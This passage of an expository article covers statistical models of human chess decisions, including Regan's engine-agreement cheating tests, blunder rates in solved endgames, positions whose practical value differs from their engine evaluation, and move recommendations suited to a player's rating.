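The error bars are wide for individuals. Regan, an International Master, played in the 2011 Canadian Open with an international rating of 2409. His 356 analysed moves gave a rating of 2525, with a 95% range from 2242 to 2809, or from ordinary master strength to world championship level. Regan and colleagues had widened the range by a factor of 1.4 because average errors in random subsets of their training data varied more than the model projected. Ranges are much narrower for large groups. For 45,870 moves by all the players in twenty elite tournaments, the estimate was 2744, with a range from 2722 to 2766. The players' average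 official rating was 2760.

A different approach is to keep the ordinary rating and use the moves to adjust it. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* describes DD-Elo, which compares each centipawn loss with the loss expected at the player's rating. Once the accumulated evidence that a player is doing better or worse than expected crosses a threshold, DD-Elo corrects the rating. The correction fades over later games. In tests on Lichess games, DD-Elo reached new rating levels only 0.28 games earlier than Elo on average during periods when a player's rating was clearly rising or falling. Its corrections were in the right direction 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DD-Elo doesn't account for the difficulty of each position, which may partly explain the weak result. The test also took the true trend from smoothed Elo ratings, so it couldn't credit DD-Elo for detecting changes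 in skill that never showed up in game results.

### Detecting engine help

The model can also test whether someone plays too well for their rating. The sum of p₀ over all the positions a player faced is the expected number of times the player chooses the engine's first move. The standard deviation of this count is the square root of the sum of p₀(1 − p₀). The z-score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation.

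Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, gives about 50% as the expected agreement with Stockfish 16 for a player rated near 2100. Suppose such a player makes 250 moves in a tournament and p₀ is 0.5 in every position. The model expects 125 matches, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.9. If the player makes 155 matches, then

z = (155 − 125) / 7.9 = 3.8.

But if the positions were unusually forcing, with an average p₀ of 0.56, the expected number of matches would be 140 and z would be only 1.9. Regan writes that this is the most common outcome of a full test. A quick screening flags a player, and the full analysis then shows the positions were easier than usual.

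The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has approved only Regan's method for this purpose. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), he combines z-scores for agreement with the engine's first move, agreement with any equally good move, and average scaled loss. A combined score above 5.00 in a face-to-face event, or 4.25 online, creates a presumption of cheating that the player must rebut. A score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence. The player with 155 matches would fall short of the first threshold on this test alone, even before allowing for error in the model.

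The thresholds are high because few people cheat face to face. Regan puts the rate at around one player in 10,000. About 62 of every 10,000 honest players would score above 2.50 by chance, so at that threshold false alarms would outnumber cheaters by at least 60 to one. An honest player would score above 5.00 only about once in 3.5 million. Regan's estimate for online play is closer to one cheater in 50, so a lower threshold gives similar confidence there. FIDE can discipline people who make unfounded accusations. In July 2026, it suspended former world champion Kramnik for at least a year, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026).

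A cheat needs little engine help if it comes at the right moments. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had Stockfish play itself at a rating of 1500 on both sides, while a full-strength copy could choose a limited number of White's moves. White averaged 0.51 points per game without help. One engine move at a random point in the game raised this to only 0.512, and five raised it to 0.585. When the helper stepped in only if the gain from acting now exceeded the gain it expected from waiting, one move raised the average to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.82. By Elo's formula, a player with an advantage of about 150 rating points would average 0.71.

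Keren did not test this on people. Lichess players convert good positions into wins less reliably than the weakened engine does at the same rating, so he lowers the estimate for one helped move to 0.63. That is still worth about 90 rating points and would be hard to detect from agreement with the engine. In the tournament above, one helped move in each of nine games could add at most nine matches, or 1.1 standard deviations. Because the expected z-score grows with the square root of the number of moves, the player would need to cheat this way in about twenty such tournaments for it to reach 5. Tests that weigh large errors might detect the cheating sooner.

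### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats every move as a separate decision, but players often follow a plan for several moves. In *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* (2024), Regan gives the example of the double blunder at the 2014 world championship, where Carlsen made a serious mistake and Anand, busy with his own plan, missed it. Linked decisions don't change the expected number of matches, but they can make the total vary more than the model projects. Widening the range by the factor of 1.4 is equivalent to having about half as many independent moves. Regan and colleagues attribute the extra spread to modelling error in general, so linked decisions may account for only part of it. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) still corrects for linked decisions after calculating the probabilities.

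The model also uses the same s and c for all of a player's positions. One check uses positions where at least ten moves are within a quarter of a pawn of the best. A 2019 version of the model, with its settings for players rated 2700, projected that they would find the best move 31.1% of the time, and players rated 2600 to 2800 actually did so 30.9% of the time, so the curve seems to hold for this kind of position. The model has no input for the clock, though, and the curve doesn't hold under time pressure. In top tournaments, average error rises sharply as players approach move 40, where the first time limit usually ends, and drops back immediately afterwards.

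The third assumption, that people respond to the engine's final evaluations, is the most doubtful. When two moves tie for best, the model should give them equal probabilities. Yet Regan reports in his seminar notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, that players chose the one Rybka listed first 58% of the time, though they could not see its list. He later confirmed that the engine kept tied moves in the order of their earlier scores, so the move listed first had usually scored higher at lower depths. People seem to be drawn to moves that look good early in a search, even if a deeper search rates another move equally good.

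### Using shallow searches to model what players see

An engine's scores at successive depths show how a move looks under deeper analysis. In the 2008 world championship match, Anand set a trap for Kramnik, who fell into it by capturing with a knight. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a post by Regan about work with his doctoral student Tamal Biswas, follows Stockfish's scores for the capture. The capture looked good from depth 9 to 14, but at depth 15 the engine found the knight move that won the game for Anand. A model that uses only the final score treats the capture as a plain error and gives it too low a probability.

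Biswas measured how much the best move's score rises as the search deepens. Players rated 2700 found the move about 70% of the time when the rise was small, but only about 30% of the time when it was large. The original model cannot distinguish between these cases.

Regan first gave each player a typical search depth and estimated it along with s and c. The estimates were unstable, and the depth often drifted towards zero whatever the players' strength, perhaps because noisy scores at the lowest depths happened to match their moves. He concluded that features of the position influence when a player is satisfied and stops looking, and that depth is not primarily a property of the player.

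He and Biswas then looked only at moves on which players had erred. At each depth, they averaged the engine's scores for the moves played and for the best moves. At low depths, the mistakes scored as well as the best moves or better, and at some depth the two averages crossed. In more than a million analysed moves, the crossing depth rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just over 10 for the best players. Stronger players' mistakes take more search to expose, so one can measure skill from errors alone.

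This was harder to build into the prediction formula. In 2016, Regan and Biswas added a third parameter, h, for the influence of shallow scores. The extended formula fitted large groups of players very well but became unstable for individuals. In *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019), Regan announced a version that sets most of this influence in advance. The original formula always makes the engine's first choice the most likely move, even for beginners. The new version makes an inferior move the most likely in 10 to 20% of positions, so it can predict that a player will fall into a trap.

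In positions with at least ten nearly equal moves, the new version's most likely move matched the move played 20.0% of the time for novices, up from 17.8%, and 34.6% of the time for elite players, up from 30.9%. Over all positions, the gain was only one or two percentage points. It matters more for cheating tests, because every additional correct prediction is of a move other than the engine's first choice. A player who keeps finding the engine's move when the model predicts a different one stands out more, and Regan estimates that this can raise a z-score by 0.5 or more. The new version is also more prone to false positives. It flagged a few short draws in which the players had mostly repeated openings from memory, because it treated them as having found moves that only a deep search would reveal. To avoid this, the standard procedure removes memorised moves before testing.

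Regan now uses the engine's deepest scores to judge how good a move was and its shallower scores to predict whether someone would play it. The shallower scores still measure how hard a move is for an engine to assess, and people may find different things hard. Neural predictors such as Maia don't use an engine's difficulty as a proxy for a person's, because they learn directly from human moves.

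## Blunders in solved endgames: difficulty against skill

Regan estimates how hard a move is to find from the way an engine's scores change as it searches deeper. Anderson and colleagues use a much simpler measure of difficulty, the share of legal moves that are mistakes. In endgames with up to six pieces, this share predicts errors far better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

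Anderson and colleagues chose these small endgames because a tablebase gives the true result of every move, so a blunder is any move that worsens the result. Some positions also appear thousands of times in the data, so they could compare weak and strong players on the same problem.

The study drew on about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million games from international tournaments. It left out positions where no legal move is a blunder, including all lost positions, since the player's result can't get any worse. It counted a position only the first time it came up in a game. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. For the server games, the study concentrated on those in which each player had three minutes for the whole game.

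### Blunder potential

If a position has n legal moves and m of them are blunders, its blunder potential is

B = m/n.

This is the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

m / (c(n − m) + m) = B / (c − (c − 1)B).

Anderson and colleagues found that this curve roughly matches the actual blunder rates, with c at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The table gives the rates calculated from the formula.

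| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

When half the available moves are blunders, an amateur errs about once in 16 decisions and a tournament player about once in 100. Both error rates rise slowly as that share grows, then steeply when few sound moves remain.

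The curve is a softmax choice model in which moves have only two values, one for sound moves and one for blunders. The number c equals exp(b·g), where b is the rationality parameter and g is the gap between the two values. So a softmax can describe average error rates quite well, though Regan found that it fits choices among particular moves badly. The curve also treats all blunders alike, whether they turn a win into a draw or into a loss.

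### More dangerous positions and better players

Anderson and colleagues grouped the positions by blunder potential and plotted the blunder rate against rating in each group. Higher-rated players blundered less in every group, and the proportional reduction was about the same across groups. But the groups' blunder rates hardly overlapped. Players rated 1200 blundered less often at a given blunder potential than players rated 1800 did when it was 0.2 higher. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

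Small differences in blunder rate add up over the many decisions in a game, so they can be consistent with Elo's formula, which gives a player with a 600-point lead an expected score of 0.97. With ten seconds left, blunder rates on the server ranged from about 5% to 7.5%, depending on rating. If errors were independent, a player with the lower rate would get through 20 such moves without a blunder 36% of the time, compared with 21% for a player with the higher rate.

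Blunder potential affects error rates partly because even a random mover errs more often when more of the moves are wrong. The comparison also depends on the range of players in the data, and skill could matter more in a pool that ran from beginners to world champions. Still, the result shows that a modest difference in positions, as with Anna and Ben, can easily hide a large difference in ability.

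Extra time made little difference to the blunder rate as long as a player had more than about ten seconds left for the rest of the game. Below that, the rate rose sharply, and in the last moments players of all ratings blundered on about 11% of moves. Skill therefore helped least under the most extreme time pressure, perhaps because players need a few seconds to use it. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher.

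Players also blundered more on moves they spent longer on. When they had at least 20 seconds left, they blundered on about 4% of the moves they played almost instantly and more than 8% of the moves that took over three seconds. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players slow down when they are unsure and that the extra seconds don't fully make up for the difficulty, so the thinking itself probably didn't cause the errors. In the 2016 version of their paper, they report the same pattern within a single position, so it doesn't come only from some positions being harder for everyone. A position may also be harder for one player than for another with the same rating.

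### Predicting who will blunder

To compare the three kinds of information directly, Anderson and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, to predict whether a player would blunder. They started with 6.6 million decisions from the 320,000 most common positions on the server. Because blunders are rare, they discarded most of the sound moves, leaving 600,000 decisions of which half were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

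| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| Numbers of blunders and sound moves, with blunder potential | 73% |
| The same counts for the opponent's replies | 72% |
| Both sets of counts | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Everything | 75% |

Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve the model's accuracy. On the tournament games, which had no clock times, accuracy reached 77%, and the difficulty of the position again accounted for all of it.

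The counts for the opponent's replies are meant to measure how visible a blunder is. If the opponent has only one way to punish a bad move, the player may not notice that it is bad. As expected, in positions with a single sound move, players blundered more when their mistakes were harder to punish. In positions with a single blunder, the relationship reversed, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain why.

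They also gave a similar task to 720 visitors to chess forums. Each question showed two positions, with the players' ratings and remaining times, and asked in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time, and the model 79%. The comparison favored the model, though, because its inputs included blunder potential, which uses a tablebase to count the wrong moves. The visitors had to work that out themselves. In most tasks nobody has such a count, so the model's accuracy doesn't show how well one could predict errors when the right answers are unknown.

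The ranking of predictors changes when the position is held fixed. For each of the 25 positions with more than 500 blunders, Anderson and colleagues built a balanced set of blunders and sound moves. Ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, time alone with 54%, and both together with 63%. Rating is therefore a fair guide to which of two players will blunder in the same position, though it is a weak guide to which decisions will go wrong across many different positions.

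The position and the player do not fully explain the blunder rate. In more than 10% of frequent positions, the rate differed by at least 5 percentage points depending on which of the two most common moves the opponent had just played. In more than 1%, it differed by at least 20 points. Yet the previous move almost never affects which moves are sound. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because a previous move could have as few as 50 cases. If two groups of 50 both had a true blunder rate of 10%, their observed rates would often differ by 5 points by chance. The larger differences are less likely to be noise, and they fit Regan's point that players follow plans for several moves. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the previous move may direct a player's attention, or may show whether the player has understood the position.

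### Positions where stronger players do worse

In most of the frequent positions, higher-rated players blundered less often. In a few, rating made no difference. In several others, which Anderson and colleagues call skill-anomalous, higher-rated players blundered more often.

Anderson and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. In each example the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so nobody had a strategic reason to give the win away. To check whether stronger players were moving too fast, they repeated the analysis using only moves that took longer than 0.735 seconds, the median for these positions, with at least ten seconds left on the clock, and found the same pattern.

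Vermont Chess News' *Data Mining Reveals the Crucial Factors That Determine When People Make Blunders* (2016) lists three of these positions, although it wrongly describes the stronger players as grandmasters. All three have only two kings and a pawn. In one, White's king is on c5, White's pawn is on b6, Black's king is on c8, and White is to move. The only winning move is king to c6. If Black's king then goes to b8, the pawn advances to b7, Black's king must go to a7, and White's king moves to c7, where it can protect the pawn until it promotes. If Black's king goes to d8 instead, Black can't stop the pawn from promoting. The other seven legal moves only draw, because Black can capture the pawn or get in front of it, so the blunder potential is 7/8, or 0.875.

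No softmax choice model with a single rationality parameter for each player can reproduce this pattern if it uses the true values of the moves. In such a model, the odds of a sound move over a worse one are exp(b·g), where g is the gap in value between them. A higher b raises these odds for every pair of sound and unsound moves, so the total chance of a blunder must fall. In the position above, that chance is

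7 / (7 + exp(b·g)).

The predicted probability of a blunder is 49% when b·g is 2 and 11% when b·g is 4. If stronger players have a higher b, the model predicts that they blunder less in every position. Giving them a lower b would fit the skill-anomalous positions, but the model would then predict that they blunder more in all other positions too. In the data, higher-rated players blundered less in some positions and more in others, so no choice of b for each rating can fit both.

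A model can fit both if it uses the values players perceive, and if those values change with experience. Anderson and colleagues compare the pattern to children learning English, who first say "spoke", then "speaked" after learning the past-tense rule, and later "spoke" again. The researchers expect that much stronger players would get these positions right, but they had too little data to check.

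They don't say which chess rule might be responsible. One candidate is the common lesson that a king should go ahead of its pawn, and that a king stuck behind its pawn usually only draws. In all three anomalous positions, White's king is one rank behind a pawn on the sixth rank. A player who knows the lesson might assume a draw and shuffle the king, hoping for a mistake, while a beginner walks the king forward and wins. This is speculation, but it could be tested against the recorded moves. If it is right, the stronger players' errors should mostly be aimless king moves rather than hasty pawn advances.

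An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule could reverse the effect of skill. Suppose weaker players apply the rule 5% of the time and stronger players 30% of the time, and that anyone who applies it picks one of the eight moves at random. When they don't apply it, weaker players err 20% of the time and stronger players, who calculate better, err 10% of the time. The weaker players would then blunder in 23% of cases and the stronger ones in 33%. The same thing could happen with demonstrators or raters who share a professional rule of thumb. Giving more weight to the most skilled would then make the errors worse in cases where the rule fails.

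### How far away the win is

Blunder potential doesn't distinguish a win in two moves from a win in thirty. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, the economists Salant and Spenkuch (2024) studied this second kind of difficulty, the length of the win, with a larger set of endgames. They took Lichess games from January 2013 to August 2020 and selected positions with up to six pieces in which the player had at least one winning move and at least one move that gave the win away. To focus on experienced players, they excluded each player's first thousand such decisions. This left about 227 million decisions by 237,000 players.

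On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves were winning. Players missed the win in about 6% of decisions, roughly a quarter of the rate expected from random moves. A player who kept the win went on to win the game 74% of the time, compared with 31% for a player who had just made a mistake.

Salant and Spenkuch measured a move's complexity mainly by its depth, the number of plies to checkmate if the winner takes the fastest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. In *Complexity and Choice* (2021), an earlier version of the study, players made mistakes in about 3% of decisions when the shortest win took 15 plies or fewer, and in more than 20% when it took over 60. Mistakes still increased with depth among positions with the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves, so depth adds difficulty that blunder potential does not measure.

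Depth also affects which winning move people choose. Salant and Spenkuch estimate that, with the other moves held fixed, an increase in depth of about 18 plies lowered a winning move's chance of being chosen by 13.9 percentage points. The average chance for a winning move was 16.7%. A softmax model based on the tablebase's results would give all winning moves in a position the same probability, because they all have the same value.

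To check whether players simply prefer to win quickly, Salant and Spenkuch used a second measure of complexity, the number of replies a move leaves the opponent. Among winning moves of equal depth, those that left more replies led to slightly quicker wins in practice, since the opponent had more chances to go wrong. Players still chose them less often, which a preference for quick wins can't explain.

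They also ran an experiment to test whether complex moves are harder to judge. In April 2023, they recruited 3,966 online players and showed each of them up to 25 endgame positions with one move highlighted. The players had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether the move won, drew or lost, and correct answers earned tickets in a prize draw. The players misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves, and increasing the depth by about 14 plies raised the error rate by 9 percentage points. Because the players only judged moves and didn't choose them, this is good evidence that depth makes people less accurate, whatever method they use to choose.

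### Stopping at the first good move

Salant and Spenkuch used complexity to test whether people choose as maximisers or satisficers. A maximiser evaluates several moves, with some error, and plays the one that looks best. A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, considers moves one at a time and plays the first that seems good enough.

Suppose a position has two winning moves, and one of them becomes harder to judge. A satisficer will more often reject that move by mistake and go on to choose the other. A maximiser will make larger errors about the harder move in both directions, so it will sometimes overrate that move enough to prefer it, and so choose the other move less often. In the data, players chose the other winning move more often, including in positions with ten or fewer legal moves and in slow games. Salant and Spenkuch then tested the 61,337 players with at least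 a thousand decisions each, and rejected maximising for more than 80% of them.

The test rejects one kind of maximising, in which complexity makes judgements noisier but does not lower them on average. A player who looks at every move and marks down the ones she can't work out would also favour simple wins, so her choices would look much like satisficing. Either way, these players don't fit the usual model, in which a person sees the value of every option and adds random noise of a fixed size.

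The 2021 version also compared players with chess titles, such as grandmaster, with everyone else. In positions with the same mix and depth of moves, titled players made mistakes 0.8 percentage points less often, where the average rate was 6%. The gap was small or absent when the shortest win took fewer than 25 plies and became clear only when it took longer. Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, found that skill cut errors by a similar proportion at every level of blunder potential. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because even a large proportional cut is small in percentage points when errors are rare. Titled players also had a larger advantage in slow games, which fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that stronger players gain more from extra time.

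Salant and Spenkuch also found that the kind of wrong move matters. Adding a drawing move to a winning position raised the mistake rate by 0.81 points, but adding a losing move raised it by only 0.25. Blunder potential counts both as one more wrong move, so it overstates the danger of obviously bad moves.

### Limits of the endgame evidence

Both studies cover only endgames with few pieces, where the result of every move is known. Nobody can calculate blunder potential exactly for the crowded positions where most of a game takes place, so the ranking of difficulty over skill may not hold there. Most of the decisions were also very fast. Anderson and colleagues' results on time come from three-minute games, and players in the Lichess data took 1.7 seconds per move on average. But Salant and Spenkuch got similar results in slow games. When they repeated their main tests on international tournament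 games, 16 of 20 estimates were statistically significant and had the same sign, and the other four were inconclusive.

A tablebase also doesn't measure how difficult a move makes the opponent's task. Suppose two moves both keep a draw, but the opponent can reply to the first with almost anything and still draw, while only one reply to the second draws. Most players would prefer the second move. Anderson and colleagues note that one could call the first a softer kind of blunder, because it gives up a chance of winning. They kept to the strict definition. The softer one would require knowing how often people go wrong from each position, which can't be worked out from perfect play.

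## Positions that are equal for the engine and unequal for people

Records of human games show how people fare from a position. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, used such records to test whether positions that are equal for an engine are also equal for people. If they are not, a score based on engine evaluations may be the wrong way to measure some human decisions.

Park took opening positions from 26.4 million Lichess games played in October 2025 by people rated at least 1000. Stockfish 18 searched the most common positions to depth 28, and Park kept those with a stable evaluation within 10 centipawns of zero. This left 1,661 positions, which players reached 16.1 million times in about nine million games.

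Raw results from these positions would be misleading, because in some lines White is usually the stronger player. Park therefore fitted a curve that predicts White's score from the players' ratings and the time control. For equally rated players in blitz, it predicts 51.5%. A position's skew is the average difference between the actual results and the predictions. If the curve predicts 52% for White and White scores 55%, the skew is +3 percentage points.

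Most skews are small, and they favour White in some positions and Black in others. The median size is about two percentage points, equivalent to roughly 20 rating points in Park's data.

### Testing whether the skews are real

Differences of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. To check, Park divided the accounts at random into two groups, kept only games between members of the same group, and measured every skew separately in each group. Some openings favour one side as a whole, so Park also subtracted the average skew of its opening from each position's skew.

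Park then fitted a line that predicts the second group's skews from the first group's. Its slope, which Park calls the replication slope, was 0.69. If White does 4 percentage points better in one position than in the opening as a whole in the first group, the line predicts that White will do 0.69 × 4 = 2.8 percentage points better in the second. If the skews were only chance, the slope would be close to zero. Park shuffled the second group's skews among positions from the same opening 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced a slope that high.

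The slope is below 1 mainly because noise in the first group's skews flattens the line. Park estimates that about 66% of the variation in those skews is real. Dividing the slope of 0.69 by 0.66 gives roughly 1.05, so without noise the slope would be about 1. Among the 150 most common positions, which have the least noise, the slope was 0.94. The skews from October 2025 also predicted those from June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

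In 71 positions, the skew was at least five percentage points in the same direction in both groups. Park shows six of them. Three are sharp, including one from the Englund Gambit, with skews of 8 to 18 percentage points. The other three are quiet, including one from the Advance Caro-Kann, but still have skews of 8 to 11 points, so traps can't be the whole explanation. Neither can Regan and Haworth's finding that players lose more per move when they are behind, because neither side is behind when the evaluation is zero.

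Players on the disfavoured side also think longer. In the 71 positions, they took an average of 4.2 seconds over their next move, compared with 2.5 seconds for players on the favoured side. In positions from the same openings with little skew, the average was 3.2 seconds. One extra second is too little to decide a game, so Park treats the extra time as a sign of the disadvantage rather than its cause.

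Park concedes that the same results could arise because players choose their openings. Someone who has memorised a line will steer games into it, and her side will score well because she is prepared, even if the position is no easier to play. The favoured side's quick moves fit this explanation, because prepared players can play from memory. Comparing positions within an opening removes the effect of choosing that opening, but specialists may still choose one narrow line within it more often than other players do. Park has registered a follow-up experiment that assigns players to positions at random.

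Under either explanation, an evaluation of zero doesn't predict an even result between people. But a player deciding which position to aim for needs the experiment, because if the skews come from preparation, she would gain nothing by entering a favourable line she hasn't studied.

### The value of a position when people play it out

The human continuation value of a position is its expected result if people, not engines, play it out. One can calculate it backwards from the end of the game, as in minimax search, but with every move weighted by the chance that a person plays it. If V is White's expected score,

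V(position) = Σ p(a) · V(position after a),

where p(a) is the probability that the person to move chooses a. A position has many human continuation values, because p(a) depends on the players' ratings and the time they have left. Converting evaluations into winning chances, as Lichess does, is not a substitute. The conversion gives the same number to every position with the same evaluation, so it would miss all of Park's skews.

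An invented example shows how this value and the value under perfect play can rank moves differently. White can sacrifice a knight or exchange queens. The sacrifice wins by force if White finds a difficult follow-up; otherwise White is lost. Exchanging queens leads to an ending that is drawn if Black finds one accurate move and winning for White otherwise. The table gives the chance that these players find the key move, and White's average score afterwards, allowing for later mistakes by both sides.

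| White's choice | Key move | Chance of finding it | White's score if found | White's score if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | White's follow-up | 30% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Exchange queens | Black's defence | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Under perfect play, the sacrifice is worth 1 and the exchange 0.5. With these players, the values are

- sacrifice: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- exchange: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

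The exchange turns a won position into a drawn one, so it is a blunder by Anderson and colleagues' definition, but this player should still choose it. With the other numbers fixed, the sacrifice is better only if she would find the follow-up more than 64% of the time. Barthelemy (2025) makes the general point in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because a player has to find a precise series of best moves to get the predicted result.

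Weakening an engine is not a reliable way to estimate these values, because people convert advantages less dependably than an engine with the same rating, as Keren found. Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine, lets users enter both players' ratings to get a more realistic forecast of the result. But its search will still find combinations beyond the players' ability, according to the project's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). In the example, it could find White's follow-up and recommend the sacrifice.

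### Recommending moves that a player can follow up

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) learned both p(a) and the human continuation value from games. They further trained a Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, spread evenly over ratings from 400 to 2800. Given a position and the player's rating, the network outputs the probability of each move and a forecast of whether the player will win, draw or lose.

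Stockfish recommends the move that is best if perfect play follows. Valuemax recommends the move that leads to the best forecast for a player of a given rating. If an assistant can step in only once, Valuemax's move is the best one to recommend, provided the forecasts are right, because the player will make all the later decisions herself.

Narayanan and colleagues first compared the two kinds of advice in simulation. They drew 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400, made the recommended move, and had the network play out each game 64 times, imitating people of that rating on both sides. Valuemax's moves did better than Stockfish's at every rating, though the gain shrank from more than 2 percentage points at 800 to about 0.3 at 2400. The same network chose Valuemax's moves and played out the games, so the simulation could not reveal errors that the network made in both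 its forecasts and its play.

In another simulation, the assistant could step in repeatedly. Valuemax gave better results than Stockfish when the assistant replaced up to half of the moves of players rated 800, but only up to about 5% of the moves of players rated 2400. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves gave better results, because the assistant was increasingly likely to play the difficult follow-up itself.

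They then tested single recommendations in 600 games played by 20 players from local chess clubs. Detecting an average gain of 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points would have taken tens of thousands of games, so they used 100 positions where the network predicted that Valuemax's move would beat both Stockfish's move and typical human play by at least 20 percentage points. Players started each game from the board after a human move, Stockfish's move or Valuemax's move, with three minutes plus two seconds per move. They played against the network, which imitated a person at the position's rating.

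| Players' level | Predicted gain over Stockfish's move (percentage points) | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | at least 20 | more than 35 |
| Highest | at least 20 | no detectable difference |

Below a rating of 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives, which is good evidence that an engine's best move can be poor advice, at least in positions selected to show this. Such positions can't be very common, because if the average gain is 2.5 percentage points and Valuemax is never worse, at most one position in eight can have a gain of 20 points or more. The lack of an effect among the top-rated players also shows that the network's forecasts were wrong for them, possibly because it underestimated how well strong players would follow up Stockfish's moves.

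The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from suiting the player's own limits. In the example, exchanging queens is attractive partly because Black may miss the defence. Valuemax's moves may similarly have worked because they led the network, playing the other side, into mistakes it was trained to imitate. A test against human opponents would show whether the gain holds outside that setting.

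### Engines that play for human mistakes

An engine that starts a game without its queen depends on its opponent's mistakes. Every move loses against perfect play, so judging positions by that standard gives the engine no reason to prefer one move over another. Searching more deeply can even make it play worse.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this with Leela Chess Zero. Leela's search visits both sides' moves repeatedly and gives more visits to those that look good. With enough visits, it concentrates on the opponent's strongest replies. Joshi's version fixes the proportions of the opponent's replies after a set number of visits, then samples replies in those proportions. The engine keeps improving its own moves against an opponent who still makes some mistakes. The table shows how often each version won without its queen against a fixed opponent.

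| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the change was worth about 150 rating points.

Training also helps an engine win at a handicap. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how Leela's developers trained a network on games in which one engine started without a knight against another that emulated strong human play. In an unofficial match at that handicap, with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, the network won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew two and lost two.

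In a 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights, a deficit of six pawns by the values in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). Lichess's formula gives a player who is six pawns down an expected score of about 10%. Yet Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Lichess fitted its formula to games between players of similar strength, but Leela was far stronger than its opponents.

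With three minutes plus one second per move, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela, 20 to 14. Leela often steered games into closed positions in which its opponent could not make progress without giving back material, and players who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average. Leela's estimated rating was over 100 points higher in the faster games, although many players had also gained experience by the time they played the slower ones. These results come from blitz and don't show that Leela could give up as much material in a long game.

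### Adding the result to the engine's score

Centipawn loss would count many of Leela's successful moves as mistakes. Ismail tries to correct this with a measure called Game Intelligence, which adds the result of the game to the engine's verdict on the moves:

raw score = result − expected points lost.

For ordinary players, Ismail reduces the score when the opponent has a lower rating. Ismail scales the final scores so that Lichess players average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

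In elite games, Bobby Fischer, Carlsen and Kasparov share the highest score, 157. Fischer lost an average of 0.75 expected points per game and Carlsen only 0.66, but Fischer's better results made up the difference. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors, but didn't adjust the grandmasters' scores for their opponents' ratings, so weaker opponents could also explain Fischer's results.

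The formula can't separate the two explanations. With an engine whose evaluations never change as the game goes on, the result equals the starting evaluation, minus the player's own losses, plus the opponent's losses. Substituting this into the raw score gives

raw score = starting evaluation − 2 × own losses + opponent's losses.

In the raw score, a player gets full credit for every mistake by the opponent, whether she provoked it or not. Her own losses count twice, which penalises some good risks. Suppose a risky move loses 0.10 under perfect play but leads the opponent to lose an extra 0.15 on average. The move raises her expected result by 0.05 but lowers her expected raw score by 0.05.

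### Errors and choices that suit the player

A more direct correction is to calculate each move's loss from human continuation values. The table shows these losses for the earlier example and adds a third option, a move that loses White's queen and leaves White with an expected score of 0.05 between these players.

| White's move | Loss under perfect play | Loss when people play on |
|---|---|---|
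| Sacrifice | 0 | 0.24 |
| Exchange queens | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drop the queen | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Dropping the queen is an error both by an engine-based loss score and for the player in practice. The score also counts exchanging queens as a serious mistake, even though the exchange suits the player's limits. It counts the sacrifice as perfect, although sacrificing is a bad decision for someone who will probably miss the follow-up.

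Loss scores are most likely to count a suitable choice as an error when the engine's move works only if the player later finds difficult moves. They are more reliable when a mistake has immediate consequences, or when the player is strong enough to carry out the engine's plan. They also don't account for the benefit of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, as Leela's moves are meant to do in handicap games.

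Human continuation values don't show why a player chose a move. She may exchange queens because she knows she would mishandle the sacrifice, or because she never noticed it. To learn more, researchers could give her similar positions from just after the sacrifice and count how often she finds the follow-up. If she finds it well over 64% of the time, exchanging queens was an error for her too.

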